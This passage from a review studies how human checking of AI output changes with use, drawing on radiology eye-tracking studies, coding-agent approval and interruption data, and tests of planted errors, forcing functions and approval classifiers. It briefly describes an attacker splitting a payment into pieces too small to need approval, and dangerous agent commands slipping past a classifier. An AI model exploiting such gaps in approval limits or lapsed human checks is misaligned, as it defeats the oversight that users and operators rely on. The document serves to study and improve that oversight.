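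This doesn't show that the radiologists looked more carefully, because d′ measures the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI. Their own inspection could have worsened while the AI's information more than made up for it. In 168 readings, a radiologist who had flagged a case without AI cleared it with AI. This was correct 111 times, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer.

The ordinary speeding up that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found could explain part of the fall in reading time. Their largest fall, 23%, would reduce 21 seconds to about 16. The radiologists may have become faster still over such a long series, or remembered some of the images after six weeks. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which average reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI.

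Practice could distort the chest X-ray results in the opposite direction. Matsumoto and colleagues always showed the boxes in the first session and removed them in the second. If the radiologists got faster with practice, the boxes would seem to slow them down more than they did. Researchers can reduce this problem by having half of the participants use the AI in the first session and the other half in the second.

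### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes while they used an AI that made known mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI (about ten) but only 39% with it (five or six). The readers had the skill to find more of them, because they had done so six weeks earlier.

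Their eye movements changed much less. In these 14 cases, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without AI marks. Over that time, the drop amounts to 11 fixations instead of almost 12, and the missing fixation could have been the one that would have revealed the cancer. Taib and colleagues think the readers searched less when the AI had failed to mark the right place, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

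But the readers may have seen the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. If an AI catches most cancers, an unmarked spot is less likely to be cancer. A reader who takes this into account will dismiss more borderline spots, even after looking as carefully as before. Average fixations per second can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to compare how long the readers looked at each missed tumour with and without AI.

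When the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue, shorter fixations accompanied better decisions. Readers cleared 39% of these cases with AI, compared with 21% without it, and their average fixation was slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues link them to false alarms in their abstract.) In one healthy case, the AI's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area in that case without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

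Hall reports that the readers had little previous experience with AI, so accuracy can fall without months of use. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on chatbots from the first conversation.

### Residents, experts and AI that can be switched off

*The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, by Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, compared six residents, who were still training, with six expert radiologists as they read chest X-rays before, during and after using AI. The researchers divided each image into 49 squares and recorded the order in which a reader's eyes visited them. They calculated the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Readers with a regular search routine should produce similar sequences.

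The residents searched less systematically with AI and continued to do so after it was removed, which suggests that using AI can have an effect that lasts after people stop using it. However, the readings without AI came first and last, so tiredness could also have disrupted the residents' routine. A less systematic search can also still cover the whole image. The experts' search didn't change significantly, but with only six experts, the study could have missed a small change.

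Oveisi and Manjunatha also report that, in a search-and-rescue game with 13 participants, experts kept scanning their surroundings while novices relied more passively on an AI's guidance. But the "experts" were those who did best in tests of attention and visual search, so the result concerns differences in general ability, not domain expertise or experience with the tool.

In Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, dentists looking for tooth decay could switch the AI's marks on and off. On average, they looked at an X-ray for 44% of the total time before turning the marks on, and kept them on for about a quarter of it. The delay gave them a chance to form their own view first. When AI was available, their eyes often moved between its list of findings and the X-ray, as they would if they were comparing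 the two.

### Following the same professionals for months

None of these eye-tracking studies follows the same professionals over weeks or months of AI use. Several brought people back after two to six weeks, but only to compare their work with and without AI. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when an update makes it worse. That is plausible, but testing it would require longer studies.

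Logs from clinical software cover longer periods. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* uses records of 11 radiologists reading 18,680 chest X-rays in their daily work from September to December 2021. The radiologists could see the AI's results for two of those months. They averaged 13.3 seconds per X-ray with AI and 14.8 seconds without it.

The difference came from X-rays in which the AI found nothing abnormal. Radiologists spent 10.8 seconds on these when they could see the AI's results and 13.1 seconds when they couldn't. When the AI found an abnormality, the times were almost the same, at 18.6 and 18.4 seconds. Spending less time on images the AI has cleared may be efficient, but a radiologist has to inspect those images to catch what the AI missed. Reading times alone can't show whether radiologists missed more abnormalities when they could see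 the AI's results.

Comparing months with and without AI also doesn't show whether the radiologists became faster as they gained experience with it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the first and last weeks of AI use, allow for differences between the X-rays, and use later diagnoses to check whether the radiologists missed more abnormalities. Two months might still be too short, but a hospital could continue the same measurements for years.

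Records of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient, cover many more people. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues that followed 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation than expected without one. Documentation time includes both writing and checking, so a clinician could save 16 minutes by no longer typing notes, or more by also not reading the drafts. *For the record*, a review of these tools, describes one simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note, but it finds that few studies measure how much editing the drafts need.

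*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which code a developer looks at and for how long. The tool also records conversations with an AI assistant. A company could use it to study developers at their desks for months instead of bringing them into a laboratory, but developers who know a camera is tracking their eyes may read more carefully than usual.

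## Whether experienced users check less or check differently

If an eye tracker shows that Alex has stopped reading his assistant's code, he may have become careless or found a better use for the time. The strongest alternative to the view that checking declines with use is that experienced users learn where things go wrong and check those places instead of every step.

### How ten checks can replace a hundred

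Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Ninety are routine, and each has a 1% chance of an error that wastes five minutes. The other ten are consequential, and each has a 5% chance of an error that wastes two hours. A check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors.

| Actions the user checks | Time spent checking | Average number of errors missed | Average time lost to missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
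| All 100 | 100 minutes | 0.28 | 12.9 minutes |
| The 10 consequential ones | 10 minutes | 1.00 | 16.5 minutes |
| 10 routine ones | 10 minutes | 1.32 | 64.1 minutes |
| None | 0 minutes | 1.40 | 64.5 minutes |

A user who goes from checking everything to checking only the consequential actions misses more than three times as many errors. But the additional missed errors waste less than four minutes, and the user saves an hour and a half of checking. A user who checks ten routine actions instead does as many checks but gains almost nothing from them.

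Counting checks therefore can't decide between the two accounts. If users have become selective, their remaining checks should fall where errors are likely and serious, and the number of serious errors they miss shouldn't rise. The comparison has to use similar work at both dates.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study to support the selective account, uses records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes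 that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

The rise in interruptions doesn't offset part of the rise in automatic approval, because interruptions are measured per turn and automatic approval per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, finds that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. At four turns per session, the rise from 5% to 9% of turns adds about one interruption every six sessions. Automatic approval removes every approval prompt in a session, which could be dozens. Anthropic also reports the two rates separately, so the extra interruptions may have come from sessions in which users still approved actions by hand.

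Interruptions could rise even if nobody watched more closely. A new user who sees a bad command in an approval prompt can refuse it, but a user with automatic approval on has to interrupt the agent to stop the same command. Longer turns would also raise the rate: if the chance of an interruption in a given stretch of work stayed the same, turns twice as long would raise it from 5% to 9.75%, slightly more than the actual rise. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

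Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step without the agent.

The most experienced users in the study were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Manual approval was the default, so some may also have turned on automatic approval only once they discovered the setting.

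The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. They could be watching closely and rarely seeing a problem, or they could not be watching. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, so a rise or fall in interventions is a poor measure of vigilance.

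The evidence is mixed on whether users are selective in the checks they still make. Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks go wrong more often, people were less involved where errors were more likely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

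### Engineers surveyed six months apart

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 eligible engineers answered both times. The engineers rated whether they spent less or more time on each of six tasks when using AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more).

| Average rating | October 2024 | April 2025 |
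|---|---|---|
| Creation: designing, writing and refactoring code | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Verification: reviewing, testing and debugging | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| Difference | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Neither average changed significantly, but the difference between them did. Vella and Blincoe describe this as a shift from creating code to verifying it. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

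If these engineers had been giving up on checking as they got used to their tools, the verification average should have fallen. But a rating just below 3 means they spent about as much time on verification as they would have without AI. In both surveys, 84% felt AI had made them more productive. If they were producing more code in the same hours, each line may have received less attention even though total checking time held steady.

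The averages also combine opposite changes. Between the two surveys, 40% of the engineers raised their rating for time spent reviewing code and 23% lowered it. One engineer recalled using the tools six months earlier "with a lot more fact checking". Another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable, or just a hallucination.

Tool experience may not have caused any of these changes. Over the six months, 82% of the engineers changed their combination of tools, and Vella and Blincoe did not record how long anyone had been using AI before the first survey. People who had lost interest in AI may also have been less likely to answer the second survey.

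### What developers do while an agent works

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterwards. The researchers suggest that monitoring seemed unnecessary to the developers because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

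Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned the next task, and one mentioned watching YouTube. Park and colleagues also analysed Reddit discussions, where developers said that a good plan let them stop watching. In the first 30 threads, they marked 366 excerpts about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what people discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

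Experienced developers may therefore check differently, relying more on planning and reviewing than on watching the agent. However, more than half of the developers in the 2026 survey about approvals said that they watched the agent's output. The interviews took place a year earlier, and developers may since have begun giving agents longer tasks that are worth watching.

Reviewing only the result risks missing subtle bugs. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which the most common worry, shared by 13, was that such bugs would pass review. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

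### Are the checks in the right places?

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give some support to selective checking. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But the developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries. They also tended to trust the agent when it used a library or language they didn't know.

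Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, saw a similar pattern when they observed 13 experienced developers. The nine who were working within their expertise all carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code but closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. A developer who can't judge the code gains less from reading it, because the chance of catching an error, d, is low. But errors in unfamiliar code can do just as much harm, and the developer is less likely to notice them in any other way.

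*From Delegation to Action Approval*, which reports the 2026 survey, tests selective checking more broadly, and most of its results count against it. Of the 203 developers, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of the seven types of agent action. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

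A selective user would give an agent more freedom for some kinds of work than for others. In the survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and could also include developers adjusting autonomy to the task in their own ways. Developers' preferences were somewhat selective, with 65% wanting the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code.

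### Does domain expertise help people find errors?

Selective checking works only if users can predict where errors are likely and recognise them when they look. Domain expertise could help with both or just make people more confident. Experiments with known errors suggest that it helps, but not enough to make experts reliable.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

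| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so expertise helped almost only when it was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

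Experts also don't always know what they have produced. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a think-aloud study in which experts and novices built predictive models with AI. Experts' work scored 59% for validity and novices' 50%, and experts understood their work much better on average. Yet three of the eight experts couldn't say something as basic as whether their dataset contained a label for attrition.

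Experts can recognise many errors when asked to look for them. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, had experts rate how much they agreed with the system's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. Given a random planted error and a random correct output, there is a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the error. The result doesn't show how often they would have looked for errors without being asked.

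Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions suggests that domain experts can delegate more and still recover when things go wrong. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. But Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and by whether they corrected it or it corrected them, so people who checked well were more likely to count as experts. A verified success also required evidence such as passing tests, though work can pass tests and still contain errors. Senior developers accept agent-written code more often, which is similarly ambiguous.

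### Which studies counted missed errors

| Study | Do the remaining checks fall where errors are likely and costly? | Did it measure missed errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on autonomy | Unclear, with less human involvement in complex tasks | No |
| Vella and Blincoe | Not measured | No |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Partly, with more care for production code but more trust in unfamiliar areas | No |
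| Park and colleagues | Not measured | No |
| Huang and colleagues, on developers | Partly, with the closest reading in familiar work | No |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | Mostly not, by developers' own reports | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Not measured | Yes, but only at different levels of domain expertise |
| *EduPanel* | Not measured | Yes, but only among experts |

Two experiments described earlier come closer to a full test. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at fixing hidden defects. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction.

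The app-store experiment followed the same students for three weeks and counted the errors they missed. The students let more forbidden requests through over time, especially when the lists always looked the same. They knew which permissions they had to refuse, so they could have skimmed the harmless requests and still caught the forbidden ones. For repeated prompts, this supports the view that experienced users check less. But the students had only one chance to catch each request, whereas a developer who approves a command without reading it may still find the mistake when reviewing the code, unless the command has already done damage.

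## What has been tried to keep people checking

After three weeks, the students in the app-store experiment were still worried about the forbidden permissions, so repeating the rules would probably not have helped them much. Researchers have tried other ways to keep people checking, such as letting them see a tool fail, making them think before they accept an answer, and making checks quicker or rarer. Most of these tests took under two hours, so they can show that a measure works at first, but not whether people get used to it.

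### Training in which the tool fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested failure training on 24 engineering students, using a version of the life-support simulation. The researchers warned all the students that the automated aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. Near the end, it missed two faults and misdiagnosed the last fault.

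| | Only warned | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

By the second missed alarm, the groups did about equally well, probably because the other students had learned from the first one what the trained students had learned before a mistake counted.

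But the training didn't make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check them, and 74% of all students accepted the wrong one. In an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training did check diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include a failure of every function. This is harder with a chatbot, which can go wrong in many more ways than an alarm. If Alex sees the assistant invent a citation in training, he may still not recount the returned products.

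The students' monitoring didn't decline over the nine faults before the first missed alarm, but they trained and took the test on the same day. The effect of training may fade sooner in other settings, as it seemed to for the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Telling people about possible errors takes less effort than staging them. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people select job applicants using a dashboard that made recommendations. Participants checked more if they had read about possible system errors, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. General warnings were less effective in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. The notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more useful, and helped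 people find errors in three kinds of task. People can also easily stop noticing a warning that appears unchanged under every answer.

### Planted errors

Airports continually remind X-ray screeners to look for weapons. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and gives screeners feedback on whether they spotted them. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

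Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding searches with known targets helps people catch rare ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 real searches contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. Adding 50 searches that all contained a T, with feedback, raised the overall share to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the real searches, and false alarms stayed rare. Earlier researchers had tried making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at, but neither had solved the problem of missed rare targets.

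Planting targets mainly helped people find other targets that resembled the planted ones. When students searched for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that Becker and colleagues planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at items resembling the planted targets, but didn't inspect more items overall. If a company plants only invented citations, its staff may become good at finding those without getting better at noticing a wrong count.

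Planted targets can also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted targets against having two people search every image, at the same total workload. Participants knew about the planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with the more realistic images, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe don't recommend a clinical trial. They also note that the effect of a short burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen searches, which is a reason to spread planted errors through the work.

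At work, planted errors could help when a mistake harms the employer more than the user. Suppose Alex gets 50 answers a day, 1% of them wrong. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. A missed error wastes an hour of Alex's time, but his employer loses ten hours in total. By the cost-benefit rule, checking saves Alex time when more than 4.2% of answers are wrong, but it saves his employer time when more than 0.4% are. Adding two planted errors a day would raise the share of wrong answers Alex sees to 4.8%. He would still have little reason to look for the planted ones unless missing one had a consequence, such as the screeners' remedial training.

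In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose using planted errors to measure how well people can check work without their automated tools. The test would also include correct work, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In their example, with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ (a measure of how well someone tells wrong work from correct work) is about 0.25. Such a test could probably detect a fall in d′ from 2.1 to 1.0, as in Alex's invented example, but not a fall of a few tenths.

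Gan and Gan also propose a minimum amount of unaided checking, because people may lose the skill as well as the habit. After hospitals introduced AI into colonoscopy, the share of procedures without AI in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Lost skill is one possible reason, but doctors may also have made less effort or seen different patients. Other fields already have rules on practice. In the United States, for example, licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. Nobody has yet tested Gan and Gan's proposal on people who check AI output.

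### Learning the outcome afterwards

Another experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit does not come from feedback alone. Feedback probably matters more with AI answers, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because a user who accepts a plausible wrong answer may never find out it was wrong.

Even false feedback can make people more alert. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues sometimes told participants they had missed a target when there was none. The participants then found more of the real targets. An employer could hardly keep up this deception, and to give honest feedback on AI output, somebody has to find out which accepted answers were wrong.

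### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes users think about a question before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One forcing function made participants choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people, who took about 15 minutes each.

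| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the three designs worked about equally well, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Over all the questions, forced thinking made no significant difference to accuracy. It mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

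Participants rated the system as more complex with forced thinking (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64). Those who most wanted to use a system tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by asking users what they liked could therefore end up with one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing influence on those judgments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds that several measures meant to improve reliance have had no effect or made it worse.

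*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that asked people to think about an AI's plan for a writing task. In a one-hour session, 214 people reviewed five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The rest saw no prompts.

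People given prompts to identify assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people given what-if prompts missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people who saw no prompts. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption prompts were associated with less accurate judgements than no prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but the results point in opposite directions, so the benefit of the assumption prompts is doubtful. Users found the what-if prompts more helpful, even though people who saw them missed the most errors.

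In the same experiment, people who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their rating of the output after answering the prompts. They may have judged it more accurately the first time, or taken the prompts less seriously.

Showing a forcing function less often might keep it from becoming routine. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that forced pauses reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when they appeared only while a user's trust was high. It's still unclear what people do with the pause after months of use. Alex might think about the answer during the first 30-second pause but read his messages during the hundredth. Having to enter his own answer first would be harder to ignore, but he could type a careless guess.

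### Making checks quicker

Making checks quicker delays the point at which people stop checking but doesn't remove it, because a quicker check remains worthwhile at a lower error rate. The user described earlier, who begins by expecting one output in ten to be wrong, stops checking after 15 correct answers. If a check took 20 seconds instead of 2 minutes and caught just as many errors, this user would stop after 135.

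Five studies with 731 participants in total, cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Blanchard and colleagues find that people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources or contain visible inconsistencies. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But a source helps a user find an error only if they open it, and someone who has seen hundreds of good citations may treat the next one as proof without opening it.

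Another approach is to split an analysis into steps and assumptions that the user can edit. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which this made people better at verifying and steering data analyses. Alex might have caught his error if the assistant had listed "count units returned" as an assumption, because he could have compared it with his question.

Summaries can help people check faster, but people may also read them instead of checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes uninformative approval prompts, and plainly stating what the command would do to the user's files could help. A summary can also leave out what the user needs to see. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing recruiters data that is less condensed so that they check more of it.

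Tests are quick to run, but they find only the problems they cover. In 18 of the 200 survey responses in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers described using AI tools to look for routine problems first or as a second reviewer. One said this let human reviewers focus on design and the big picture. The survey didn't measure whether reviewers who used AI this way found more errors.

### Fewer prompts, at the points that matter

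Asking people for approval less often leaves them more attention for each request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions in which every prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next, and finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The rate at which users tire is an assumption, so the simulation can't show how many prompts are too many. In the simulation, an attacker who split a payment into pieces too small to need approval succeeded every time if the system had no limit on the total.

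Anthropic now uses a classifier, an automatic check that blocks risky actions, in place of most of Claude Code's approval prompts. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the company's study, and its success rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The human testers refused 143, including only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total blocked to 943. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful requests, but the study didn't test that. They might also pay less attention because they know a classifier is checking too. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

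Users often choose "always allow" to reduce prompts, but this can give an agent much more freedom than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a tool that limits such a permission, for example to emails within one company, and asks again if the agent goes beyond that limit. In a test with 16 people, 13 said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. With the tool, participants granted lasting permissions more often than with ordinary prompts, but each permission covered less. A rare prompt that signals a change may be harder to ignore, but a test this small can't show whether that lasts.

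In a 48-person study that *Hedwig* cites, 81% of participants preferred checkpoints at milestones during a task to confirming everything at the end. But people can prefer a checkpoint and still not use it well, as the what-if prompts showed.

*Hedwig* presents a coding agent that learns when to check in from the developer's earlier decisions. In an evaluation with simulated users, it asked a cautious user about all four changes that needed review and two that didn't. But it checks in less often with users who approve at least 90% of its requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so someone who approved Hedwig's requests as readily would soon see fewer of them, whether or not they had read them.

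### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how many of an agent's pull requests any one person reviews. They also suggest having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later. Their study did not test these proposals.

Rotating reviewers would make the work less repetitive for each of them, but the replacements might know the code less well. Rotation also changes little if everyone already reviews agents' code. Adding a second person doesn't reliably help either. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to overreliance as people working alone.

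The usefulness of auditing long runs of approvals depends on how often people normally approve. If each decision were independent, a reviewer who approves 42% of changes, like those in the last stage of Yu and colleagues' data, would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of approving any given ten in a row. Someone who approves 97% of permission prompts would have a 74% chance, so auditing every such run would cover most of their work. Reviewers might also learn to break up a run by asking for a trivial change.

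In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu and colleagues built a classifier to detect habituation from the language of reviews. It scored 0.74 on F1, which combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. But a flag can't show whether the reviewer missed anything. To find out, a team could have someone else re-review a random sample of approved changes, including some approved by reviewers with no unusual run of approvals, and then tell the original reviewers what they missed.
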